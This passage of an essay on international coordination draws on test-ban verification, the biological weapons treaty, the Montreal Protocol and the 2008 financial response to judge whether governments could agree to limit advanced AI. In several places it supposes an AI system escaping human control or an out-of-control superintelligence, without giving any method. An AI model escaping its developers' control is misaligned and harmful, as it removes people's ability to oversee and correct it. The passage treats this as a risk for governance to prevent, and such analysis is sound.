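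The main dispute in the talks was over detection. Instruments can detect explosions in the air or the sea from far away by their debris and sound waves. Underground explosions mainly produce seismic waves, which can be mistaken for those of earthquakes. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides proposed a network of about 170 monitoring posts, which they expected to identify 90% of underground events of five kilotons or more, about a third of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would have to visit the site to settle doubtful cases. The Americans wanted technical criteria to trigger these visits automatically, while the Soviet Union wanted a veto over each one.

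American officials then announced that new underground tests showed the problem was much worse than the scientists had thought. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) puts the true number at approximately zero. Soviet scientists rightly challenged the American figures, but Burr and Montford report that the Air Force work behind them was so secret that several years passed before a review found the error. Secrecy had similarly shielded General Groves's estimate of the Soviet bomb program from scrutiny.

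The error mattered because it inflated the number of inspections that seemed necessary. In the early 1960s the Americans usually asked for 20 a year, enough to sample 20% of the unidentified events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 events. The Soviet Union usually offered three, which would have covered the same 20% if there had been only 15 events. By March 1963 the Americans were asking for seven and the Soviet Union was offering three. Kennedy (1963) said in *The President's News Conference* that having come this far, "we ought to stay at it", but the two sides never agreed on a number.

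They had come closer to a different compromise in the spring of 1960. It would have banned underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, with a temporary pause on smaller ones. American experts converted magnitude (m) into explosive force in kilotons (Y) with the formula

m = 3.9 + ⅔ log₁₀ Y,

which puts the limit at about 19 kilotons. Later measurements showed that the rock at the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves much better. There, Richards and Zavales calculate, a magnitude of 4.75 corresponds to only about 2.5 kilotons. The compromise would have restricted Soviet testing far more tightly than either delegation realised. On May 1 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 over its territory, and the chance of an agreement at that month's summit disappeared.

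Fear of espionage also kept the two sides from agreeing on inspections. Khrushchev complained that the scientists who favored inspections wanted to bring in spies, and he wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. He had some grounds for suspicion, since Eisenhower saw inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed society. The trade-off between transparency and security that had helped defeat the Baruch Plan remained 17 years later, even after the missile crisis.

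In 1963 the three governments avoided the trade-off by banning only the tests that could be verified without inspectors. Their treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them to continue underground. The United States had offered versions of this in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963. Burr and Montford write that the missile crisis made both sides keener on a ban, but they credit secret messages between the leaders and Kennedy's conciliatory speech in June with breaking the deadlock. Khrushchev had also fallen out with China, which was about to test its own bomb, and the American negotiator thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China. The crisis probably sped up an agreement that other pressures were already making more likely.

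The treaty's visible effect was that the three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere, although France and China refused to join and carried on for years. But the arms race continued underground, where the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 tests over the next three decades, about one a week. Some of these explosions vented radioactive dust, and the superpowers had a "gentlemen's agreement" not to criticise each other in public over possible breaches, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013).

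The difficulty of detecting underground tests helps explain why the 1963 treaty allowed them, but it is a weaker explanation for why they were still allowed decades later. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, yet governments did not conclude a comprehensive ban until 1996, and the United States has never ratified it. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued in 1963 that superiority depended on testing "in all environments", and they accepted the limited treaty only on conditions that included further tests. Better monitoring can remove an honest objection to a treaty, but it does little to persuade people who want to keep doing what the treaty would ban.

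The same pattern could appear in an AI treaty. Governments could probably most easily agree to limit what they can observe from outside, such as very large data centres. Developers might then put more effort into improving algorithms, which a small team can work on without anyone noticing.

### Kennedy's 25 nuclear powers

Kennedy wanted a test ban partly because countries cannot easily develop a bomb without testing it. At the news conference in March 1963 he said he was "haunted" by the feeling that, unless the talks succeeded, there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

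In Schubert's terms, Kennedy's statement was a warning rather than a prediction, and governments did act. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons promised to pursue disarmament, and the others promised not to acquire them and to accept international inspections. The superpowers could agree to this more easily than to a comprehensive test ban because the inspectors would mostly visit other countries. Both also wanted to keep the number of nuclear powers small. The Americans worried most about China, and the Soviets about West Germany.

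The difference between Kennedy's figure of 25 nuclear-armed countries and today's nine doesn't measure what the treaty achieved. Many countries that could have built a bomb relied on an ally's weapons instead, and others decided that one would cost too much or make them less safe. China tested its first bomb in 1964, before the treaty existed. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined and then left. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining. Kennedy's figure may also have been too high from the start, which would make the treaty look more successful than it was.

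Whether nine nuclear powers counts as success depends on the danger. A world with nine is probably safer than one with 25, because each additional arsenal adds to the risk. But if a single out-of-control superintelligence could kill everyone, an agreement that nine governments ignored would be nearly useless. The treaty also did not stop the existing nuclear powers from building more weapons, and the world's stockpile reached about 70,000 in the mid-1980s.

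### A treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 took the opposite approach to the test ban, prohibiting countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons at all but providing for no inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Baruch had refused to accept such a veto for the atomic bomb.

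Western governments agreed to this partly because they thought they were giving up little. President Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, and a country with nuclear weapons seemed to have little need for biological ones. Even frequent inspections might also have missed a violation, because a small laboratory can grow dangerous bacteria with the same equipment that makes vaccines.

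The treaty named the Soviet Union as one of its three official custodians. The Soviet government nevertheless expanded its program soon after signing, behind a network of apparently civilian institutes that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it, and they learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

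So the Soviet Union broadly kept a narrow treaty that other countries could verify and secretly broke a sweeping one that they could not verify. Two cases cannot establish a rule, and the treaties differed in other ways. Soviet leaders lost little by moving their nuclear tests underground, whereas giving up biological weapons would have meant closing a program they valued. Some Soviet scientists also assumed that the Americans were cheating, and without inspections the Americans had no good way to show that they were not.

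The convention still helped to make biological weapons shameful, and most countries appear to have kept to it. But if one large violator is enough to cause an AI catastrophe, a ban on dangerous AI research that most countries obey would offer little protection.

### How much survival can prove

Kennedy later told his adviser Theodore Sorensen that the chance of war had been "somewhere between one out of three and even". A crisis with a one-in-three chance of war ends peacefully two times out of three, so the peaceful outcome in 1962 is only weak evidence that Kennedy overestimated the risk.

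A longer record of survival should be better evidence, but the problem with Amodei's faith in last-minute rescues applies here too, because nobody would be left to look back on a disaster that killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate the risk of such disasters from their own past will therefore tend to underestimate it. Their paper is mainly about natural disasters such as supervolcanoes, but others have applied the reasoning to nuclear war.

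Suppose that 1,000 planets like ours each go through one crisis. Half of the crises end in war, and only one war in ten leaves any historians alive. That makes 500 peaceful planets with historians, and 50 planets where historians survived a war. Looking across all 550, we would find a war in 9% of the histories, although the real risk was 50%. The histories understate the danger by a factor of 5.5. In general, if P is the chance of disaster and Q is the chance that observers survive one, the factor is

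(1 − P + PQ) ÷ Q.

It grows without limit as Q approaches zero.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts this arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he argues that it leaves out a second piece of evidence, the fact that there are still historians at all. Long survival is more likely where disasters are rare, and in his analysis the two effects cancel out. He imagines a Martian who watches Earth from a safe distance and sees many generations pass without a fatal eruption. She would reasonably conclude that such eruptions are rare. A person on Earth has essentially the same evidence and should conclude the same, even though he could not have been there to observe a fatal one.

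The disagreement can make a large difference. Suppose again that historians survive a war one time in ten. Suppose also that someone thinks the risk of war in every crisis is equally likely to be 50% or 1%, and then learns that ten crises in a row ended peacefully.

| How she treats her own survival | Chance she should give to the 50% risk |
|---|---|
| As evidence, like the Martian | 0.1% |
| As given, comparing only planets that still have historians | 28% |

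On the first view, if the risk is 50%, ten peaceful outcomes are about as likely as ten heads in a row, so she can almost rule that risk out. On the second, even dangerous planets have a 39% chance of a peaceful record if they have historians. Thomas's argument for the first view is persuasive, because it would be odd for two people with the same facts to reach different conclusions only because one of them had been in danger. But he acknowledges that his argument depends on contested assumptions about what people can learn from their own existence.

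The dispute matters less for nuclear war than it seems. A war in 1962 would have killed vast numbers of people, but it would very probably have left survivors to write about it. If the chance of survivors was 90%, the factor in the example falls from 5.5 to about 1.06. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is therefore fairly ordinary evidence, and it counts somewhat in humanity's favor.

How much it counts is a central disagreement in the debate about AI. In *How good is humanity at coordination?*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris describes two camps among people who work on extinction risks. One focuses on decades of recklessness and near misses, and tends to put the risk from AI at 40% to 80%. The other focuses on the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and tends to say 1% to 10%. Shlegeris leans towards the first camp. He concedes that he would have lost a bet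 on nuclear war, but thinks he would have won bets on whether governments would take reckless risks in that period.

The optimists reply that stories of near misses are often exaggerated, and a simple calculation gives them some support. If ten close calls had each carried a 25% risk of war, humanity would have had only a 6% chance of getting through all of them. Either humanity was very lucky, or the typical close call was less dangerous than it sounds. Perhaps more obstacles usually stand between a frightened officer and a war than the storyteller knows. On B-59 these included Arkhipov's presence and a blocked stairway, and it is hard to say whether a different submarine would have had something equivalent.

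A more familiar kind of selection bias also affects the evidence from 1962. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has died of a heart attack, which reveals almost nothing about the diet. People who cite 1962 as proof that leaders cooperate under pressure have likewise picked a crisis they already knew had ended well. In the summer of 1914, European governments had more than five weeks after the assassination in Sarajevo to prevent a general war. They had telegraphs, ambassadors and several proposals for mediation, and few of their leaders wanted the war they got.

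## The Montreal Protocol: agreement on an invisible and unfamiliar danger

Kennedy and Khrushchev knew without scientists' help that a nuclear war would be terrible. A loss of control over AI is harder to picture, but the response to ozone depletion is evidence that governments would act on such a danger. Nobody could see or feel the damage to the ozone layer, and for a decade the main evidence was a calculation. Governments still agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to cut production of the chemicals responsible, and every country has since joined the treaty.

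### From a calculation to a treaty

In June 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published a hypothesis about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases found in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Manufacturers liked CFCs because they don't burn, aren't poisonous and hardly react with anything. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Molina and Rowland reasoned that CFCs must drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. Chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

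Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is unchanged after the second step and repeats the cycle, so a single atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and harms crops.

American shoppers reacted before their government did, and sales of spray cans fell by more than half. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. The alarm then faded, and manufacturers sold more CFCs for other purposes, such as cleaning electronics. By 1987 world production was back to roughly its 1974 level.

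In March 1985, 20 countries signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s, a loss that became known as the ozone hole.

On September 16, 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. Rich countries agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, cut it by 20% from 1993 and halve it from 1998. Poorer countries got ten extra years. In London in June 1990, the members agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and two years later the rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996.

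### How much the ozone hole mattered

Negotiators deliberately set the ozone hole aside, although it looks like the warning shot that produced the treaty. In 1987 scientists were still debating whether chlorine from CFCs, changes in the sun's activity, or shifting winds had caused it, and no model had predicted such a large loss. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the hole did not influence the talks, which relied on forecasts of a slow decline in ozone worldwide.

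A research team flew aircraft into the hole in August and September 1987 and found that ozone was low where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the equations above, was high. The team announced this two weeks after the signing.

Benedick may have understated the hole's effect. The political scientist Karen Litfin has argued that it created a sense of crisis even though the delegates had agreed not to discuss it. We can't know what they would have agreed in 1987 without the hole, but its influence on the stricter London rules is clearer. By 1990 scientists had firmly linked it to CFCs, and in March 1988 a panel led by NASA had also found ozone declining over the populated northern hemisphere. Within ten days of that report, the chemical company DuPont said it would stop making CFCs, although its chairman had told senators earlier that month that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts.

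Governments took a first step based on a theory, and a much larger one after scientists agreed on the cause. This supports the coordination argument better than the early nuclear era does, because the main effort to control nuclear weapons began only after Hiroshima. But almost three years passed between the two steps on ozone.

### Why countries joined

The economist Scott Barrett, who worked on the threshold experiments described earlier, explains the treaty mainly by what each country stood to gain. For the United States, he uses the Environmental Protection Agency's 1988 estimates, which run to 2165 and are in billions of 1985 dollars.

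| | United States cuts CFCs alone | All members cut CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefit | 1,352 | 3,554 |

Most of the benefit comes from preventing deaths from skin cancer. The benefits to the United States of acting alone would have been about 65 times the costs, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Cutting CFCs was its best choice whatever other countries did, though it would have gained more than twice as much if they joined in. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) also concludes that acting alone was worthwhile for the country.

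Estimates that reach so far into the future deserve some suspicion, but this conclusion would hold even if the agency had overstated the benefits tenfold. The agency finished its analysis after the treaty was signed, so the analysis can't have persuaded the negotiators. However, President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers had reached a similar conclusion during the talks, when some of his cabinet opposed strong controls. In a comment published with a later version of Sunstein's article, Daniel Magraw questions whether cost-benefit analysis is reliable and suggests that governments may also act for other reasons.

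Britain had access to the same science, and its own researchers had discovered the hole, yet it was much more reluctant to limit CFCs. According to Orszag and Dinan's summary, Sunstein's explanation is that the two governments saw different costs and benefits at home. If he is right, knowing about the danger was not enough to make a government act.

The industry was also unusually easy to persuade. A few firms made CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's total. DuPont got only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs, and it could hope to sell the replacements. In 1986 it had said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

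Many poorer countries had less to gain from the treaty, because they wanted cheap refrigeration and because people with darker skin get fewer skin cancers. The treaty therefore barred its members from trading CFCs, and some products containing them, with countries that didn't join. The OECD called this use of trade restrictions novel in its 1997 study of the protocol.

A small example with invented figures shows how such a ban can change a country's choice. Suppose there are ten identical countries. A country loses 5 by joining the treaty, and each member's cuts are worth 1 to every country, including itself. Under the trade ban, each member also loses 1 for every non-member, and each non-member loses 1 for every member.

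| Other countries that have joined | Join, no trade ban | Stay out, no trade ban | Join, trade ban | Stay out, trade ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | −13 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | −7 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

Without the ban, every country does better by staying out, although all ten would gain if all joined. The ban makes joining the better choice once seven others are in. The first to join lose heavily, so the Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

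Members also paid poorer countries to join. The fund they created in 1990 started with $160 million for three years and would get another $80 million if China and India joined. India had been planning to make and use more CFCs. It joined in 1992, when its potential export market was shrinking and members were promising to help with the cost, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

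In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, Barrett (2009) contrasts the Montreal Protocol's credible sanctions with the weakness of climate agreements. But he doesn't think every treaty can copy them. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), he warns that trade restrictions strong enough to change a country's climate policy may lack credibility and legitimacy. A threat to stop buying refrigerators is much easier to believe than a threat to stop trading with a major economy, because it costs little to carry out.

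### The results, and the cheating that monitors caught

The protocol's members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty. If current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from the last full UN assessment, in 2022, which the World Meteorological Organization summarised in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026.

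The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of progress. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to the WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American agency that studies the oceans and atmosphere, attributes the difference to unusual winds. It reports that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

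The treaty's hardest test of monitoring involved CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. Countries had to stop producing it by 2010. Scientists can estimate how much CFC-11 the world releases without asking any government, because they know roughly how fast sunlight destroys it:

emissions = (amount in the atmosphere ÷ average lifetime) − yearly fall in the amount.

In round numbers, the atmosphere holds five million tonnes of CFC-11, which lasts about 50 years, so 100,000 tonnes should disappear each year. If the total falls by only 45,000 tonnes, emissions must have added 55,000. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators can explain steady emissions at that level, but they can't easily explain a sudden rise.

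In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported that annual emissions of CFC-11 had grown by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012. Investigators from an environmental group then found Chinese foam factories that admitted using the chemical. In 2019 scientists using measurements from South Korea and Japan traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government cracked down, and global emissions that year were back to about their level before the rise.

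The episode shows that outsiders can catch secret cheating and that a powerful country may then correct it. But detection can be slow, and here more than five years passed between the start of the rise and the first public report. The team could locate the source partly because monitoring stations happened to be downwind. Nobody firmly identified where the rest of the increase came from.

Monitoring is still incomplete. In September 2026 the WMO warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). In Kigali that November, the treaty's members discussed new stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on arrangements for host countries. They also considered why the atmosphere contains more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, than countries' reported emissions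 can explain. They asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily.

An exemption in the treaty may now be doing more harm than the illegal CFC-11 did. It covers ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that leakage was much higher than that. *Industrial ODS feedstock emissions may delay ozone recovery* (Refindustry) reports that it has reached 3.6% and that use of these chemicals as ingredients grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. Together, the higher leakage and increased use would make emissions about 19 times what the old assumption implied for 2000. These emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes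 by seven years.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

A few companies build the most capable AI models, much as a few companies made most CFCs, so governments have fewer firms to persuade and watch. But DuPont was giving up a minor product, while advanced AI is the whole business of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. A trained model is also easier to copy than a chemical plant.

Replacing CFCs left people with much the same refrigerators and spray cans. Nobody has a safe substitute that would do what superintelligence could. Narrower AI systems for medicine or engineering might provide some of the benefits, but it is unclear how many. A defender of the coordination argument could answer that CFC substitutes were not ready in 1986 either, and that firms developed them because they expected limits. Limits on AI might likewise push companies to invest in better methods of control.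 But chemists had an easier task, because they knew they needed molecules that would break down lower in the atmosphere and could test candidates in a laboratory without endangering anyone.

Cheating would also bring much larger gains in AI. A foam factory that used CFC-11 saved a little money, and countries did not fear that a rival with cheaper foam would dominate them. Even the Soviet Union joined during the Cold War, after negotiators let it finish some CFC plants already in its five-year plan. At Kigali the members agreed on $695 million to help poorer countries over the next three years. Amodei expects AI to be worth trillions of dollars a year, so payments of hundreds of millions would not persuade a leading AI power to stop.

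The greatest difference may be what a country gains by acting alone. Each tonne of CFCs that the United States gave up slightly reduced the damage to the ozone layer, even if other countries kept polluting. Judging by the earlier models, a country that stops alone in an AI race may remove little of the danger unless it is well ahead.

Governments would also find it harder to detect cheating on an AI agreement than on the Montreal Protocol. CFCs spread through the air to instruments in other countries, so scientists could find a violation without entering a factory or learning military secrets. This avoided the problem of intrusive inspections, which had troubled negotiators over atomic bombs and underground tests. Apart from very large data centres, little about AI development is visible from outside.

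Time is the other major difference. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper and the Montreal Protocol, while the AI forecasts of November 2026 leave roughly one. Governments have had longer if we count from 2014, when Bostrom published his warning in *Superintelligence*, but they made little use of most of those 12 years. Delay also does less harm when the damage builds up slowly. The ozone layer can still recover even though the treaty's limits began only in 1989, whereas a treaty signed after an AI had escaped human control might achieve nothing.

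The protocol's procedure for tightening limits could help an AI treaty keep up with the technology. Members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, and the change binds everyone about six months later without new ratification. They used this procedure to phase out CFCs sooner. Members of an AI treaty could use it to lower a cap on computing power as algorithms improved, although six months would be too slow for the fastest takeoffs.

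## The 2008 financial crisis: coordination within weeks

The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can act together on an unfamiliar danger, but it took them 13 years. The 2008 financial crisis is better evidence of how fast they can move. Lehman Brothers, a large American investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on September 15, and banks in several countries began to fail. Within a month, six central banks had cut interest rates together, governments had put public money into their biggest banks, and the United States was offering unlimited dollars to four foreign central banks.

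### The year before Lehman

The trouble had started 13 months earlier, on August 9, 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three funds because it could no longer value the risky American home loans behind them. *International Coordination of Economic Policies in the Global Financial Crisis* (Truman 2019) describes how officials explained away this and other warning signs. Ben Bernanke, chair of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had told Congress that March that the damage seemed "likely to be contained". In September, regulators assured central bank governors that the market for these loans was too small to bring down a major bank.

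Some of the officials had studied the danger and still underestimated it. In 2005, Federal Reserve staff simulated a 20% fall in American house prices and found that the economy would cope fairly well. Their simulation left out a feedback loop in which falling house prices weaken banks, and weaker banks then drag down the rest of the economy.

European officials mostly thought the problem was American and would stay in America. The European Central Bank (ECB) was still raising interest rates in July 2008 because it was worried about inflation. Truman thinks that vigorous action in the autumn of 2007 would have cost much less than the crisis did. He has the benefit of hindsight, and admits that in April 2007 he put the risk of a hard landing for the world economy at only 10%, even if fear took over the markets.

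The American authorities tried to find a rescuer for Lehman, but negotiations in Britain, Japan and South Korea failed. European officials had often complained that bailouts encourage recklessness, yet they blamed Washington for not saving the bank. The government had no legal authority to deal with an insolvent investment bank, which the economist Barry Eichengreen considers the worst policy failure of the crisis. Truman replies that customers and lenders were already fleeing several other large institutions, so a rescue might only have postponed the panic. Both accept that Congress would have refused to grant the authority beforehand. A senior congressman had told the Treasury and the Federal Reserve that this was politically impossible.

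### What took days and what took years

| Action | Date | Time after Lehman's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve offers more dollars abroad and adds three central banks | September 18, 2008 | 3 days |
| Congress passes a $700 billion bank rescue | October 3, 2008 | 18 days |
| Six central banks cut interest rates together | October 8, 2008 | 23 days |
| Federal Reserve removes the first limits on its dollar lending abroad | October 13, 2008 | 4 weeks |
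| G20 leaders meet for the first time | November 15, 2008 | 2 months |
| G20 leaders set up the Financial Stability Board | April 2, 2009 | 6½ months |
| Regulators publish the Basel III banking rules | December 2010 | 2 years and 3 months |
| United States approves the IMF reforms promised in London | December 2015 | 7 years and 3 months |
| Basel III's original transition period ends | January 2019 | 10 years and 3 months |

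The fastest measure was to expand swap lines, agreements that let foreign central banks borrow dollars from the Federal Reserve. Many European banks had bought American mortgage investments with short-term dollar loans. When lenders stopped renewing these loans, the banks needed dollars at once, but the ECB could create only euros.

Suppose the ECB wants $10 billion when a euro costs $1.25. It gives the Federal Reserve €8 billion, receives the dollars, and lends them to banks in the euro area. After 84 days it returns the $10 billion and gets back its €8 billion, whatever a euro is worth by then. It also pays about $70 million in interest, at 3% a year. If one of those banks fails to repay, the ECB bears the loss.

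On September 18 the Federal Reserve (2008) added $180 billion to the limits on these lines and opened new ones for Japan, Britain and Canada. Eleven days later it raised the combined limit from $290 billion to $620 billion, and in mid-October it removed the limits for the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Switzerland and Japan. Borrowing peaked in December at more than $580 billion, and the foreign central banks repaid all of it.

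Coordinating interest rate cuts took longer. On October 8, the central banks of the United States, the euro area, Britain, Canada, Sweden and Switzerland cut rates together, according to the Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2008). The Bank of Japan, whose main rate was already only 0.5%, expressed support. China cut rates the same day but had not coordinated with the others. The ECB had been reluctant to cut a week before, according to PBS (2008). Bernanke told his colleagues that a joint cut would help the ECB "get out of the corner" its tough talk on inflation had put it in. A joint announcement might similarly help AI companies and governments back down after publicly committing to win a race.

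Governments at first rescued their banks separately, and sometimes at each other's expense. On September 30 Ireland guaranteed nearly all the debts of its main banks, which encouraged savers in Britain to move their money there. On October 4 euro area leaders failed to agree on a common approach. Four days later Britain announced a plan to put £50 billion of public money into its banks and guarantee £250 billion of their new debt. On October 10 finance ministers and central bankers from the G7 (2008), a group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed on five short commitments, including promises to prevent the failure of important banks and to avoid measures that might damage other countries. The euro area adopted the British approach that weekend, and on October 13 American officials persuaded the heads of nine large banks to accept public money whether they wanted it or not.

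The G20, which includes China, India and Brazil as well as the G7 countries, had existed since 1999 as a forum for finance ministers and central bankers. Its leaders first met in Washington in November 2008 and promised not to raise new trade barriers for a year. In London in April 2009, they announced $1.1 trillion of international financing. The total was exaggerated, because it included $250 billion for trade finance that counted the same money several times as traders repaid and borrowed it again. Share prices had stopped falling a month before the London summit.

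The London summit created the Financial Stability Board by giving an older forum of regulators more members and a broader mandate. The board coordinates national regulators but can't compel them. Basel III, a common standard for banks, took longer. It requires banks to fund at least 7% of their assets, weighted by risk, with shareholders' money that can absorb losses, up from an earlier minimum of 2%. Each country then had to write the standard into its own law.

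A permanent rule changes who bears the costs for years, whereas an emergency loan lasts for weeks and leaves existing rules in place. Those who would lose from a permanent rule therefore have more reason to fight it, and they have more time to do so. Some of the new laws also made future emergencies harder to handle. In 2010 Congress restricted the Federal Reserve's power to lend to individual firms and removed a broad power to guarantee bank debt, partly because voters resented the bailouts.

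Even the emergency measures might be too slow for a fast AI takeoff. Central banks made their joint rate cut 23 days after Lehman failed. At the 50-fold research speed that "AI 2027" reaches in September, more than three years' worth of research would happen in that time. The crisis had begun 14 months before the cut, with the BNP Paribas announcement.

### Why central banks could move so fast

On September 29 the House of Representatives rejected the bank rescue bill. That same morning, the Federal Reserve (2008) announced that it was more than doubling its swap lines, which didn't require Congress's approval. American share prices fell by more than 7% that day, and Congress passed an amended bill that Friday. Legislators can evidently change their minds within a week when they immediately see the damage in share prices, but no stock index measures the risk of losing control of AI.

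The Federal Reserve was also using a familiar tool. It had set up its first swap lines in the 1960s and had used one to get dollars to Europe after September 11, 2001. Sheets, Truman and Lowery (2018) recount in *The Federal Reserve's Swap Lines* that its policymakers had their main argument about using the lines in this crisis in December 2007, nine months before Lehman failed. Some thought foreign central banks should spend their own dollar reserves, or feared that new lines would alarm the markets. The policymakers approved modest lines for the ECB and the Swiss central bank. After Lehman failed, they hardly debated adding more advanced economies, because they had already settled the legal terms and most of the objections.

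Personal contacts helped too. Central bankers meet regularly, and at one meeting in October 2008 the governor of Mexico's central bank asked Federal Reserve officials for a swap line. Less than three weeks later, the Federal Reserve gave Mexico, Brazil, South Korea and Singapore swap lines of $30 billion each. Contacts did not guarantee help, however, as the Federal Reserve turned down Iceland.

The Federal Reserve chose countries whose troubles could spread back to the United States. European banks short of dollars were already pushing up American interest rates each morning and selling American mortgages to raise cash. Lending to them through the ECB cost the Federal Reserve nothing, carried almost no risk and earned interest. Helping was therefore in America's interest regardless of what other countries did, as protecting the ozone layer had been. A pause in AI development may not be in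 America's interest unless other countries pause too.

The trade pledge is a closer comparison with AI, because a government under pressure to save jobs has a reason to shut out imports while hoping that others stay open. Countries raised far fewer trade barriers than expected from past recessions. Truman cites research that attributes this partly to the pledge and to close monitoring by several organisations. Monitoring was easy, however, because a tariff works only if customs officers and importers know about it.

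The early measures were much too small. The ECB's first swap line was for $20 billion, but it eventually borrowed more than $310 billion. Sheets and colleagues helped run the response and so have a stake in calling it a success, but they say the first plans were at least ten times too small. They cite a 2010 study by William Allen and Richhild Moessner, which found that the strain in money markets eased substantially only after the Federal Reserve removed the limits on swap lines. The joint rate cut did not stop the slide either. American income per person fell by 5.3% and took almost six years to recover.

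The remedy also worked by reassuring people, which would not make an AI system that has escaped its developer's control any safer. People run on a bank partly because they expect others to, so a credible promise of unlimited money can stop the run before anyone spends the money. Brazil and Singapore never borrowed from their swap lines, yet investors began to see both countries as safer when the Federal Reserve announced the lines. Investors also grew more confident in countries without swap lines, so the lines may not fully explain the change.

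### Preparing for an AI crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, uses the financial crisis to argue that governments should plan now what they will do after an AI crisis. It concludes that binding international coordination on AI is currently "close to impossible". The United States has little desire to restrain its own companies, and China cannot accept inspectors who would need access to its models. Regulators also have far less money than the industry. The European Union set aside €1 billion to enforce its AI law, while forecasters expected the largest cloud computing companies to invest $527 billion in 2026 alone.

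Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis could briefly leave governments with more to lose from inaction than from cooperation. Examples include a financial crash caused by AI, a deadly mistake by an autonomous weapon, or a loss of control over an AI system. The opportunity passes as attention moves on, so the result depends on what governments have already prepared.

According to Chatham House, the response in 2008 succeeded because all the major economies suffered, people understood the cause, suitable institutions already existed, and a few officials had the authority to act. During COVID-19, by contrast, it finds that weak institutions and disputed facts prevented a coordinated response. Its third case is WannaCry, malware that locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. A lone researcher stopped it by registering a web address. Britain, whose hospitals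 had suffered badly, then strengthened its cyber defenses, but the attack led to few international rules because no institution had the authority to write them.

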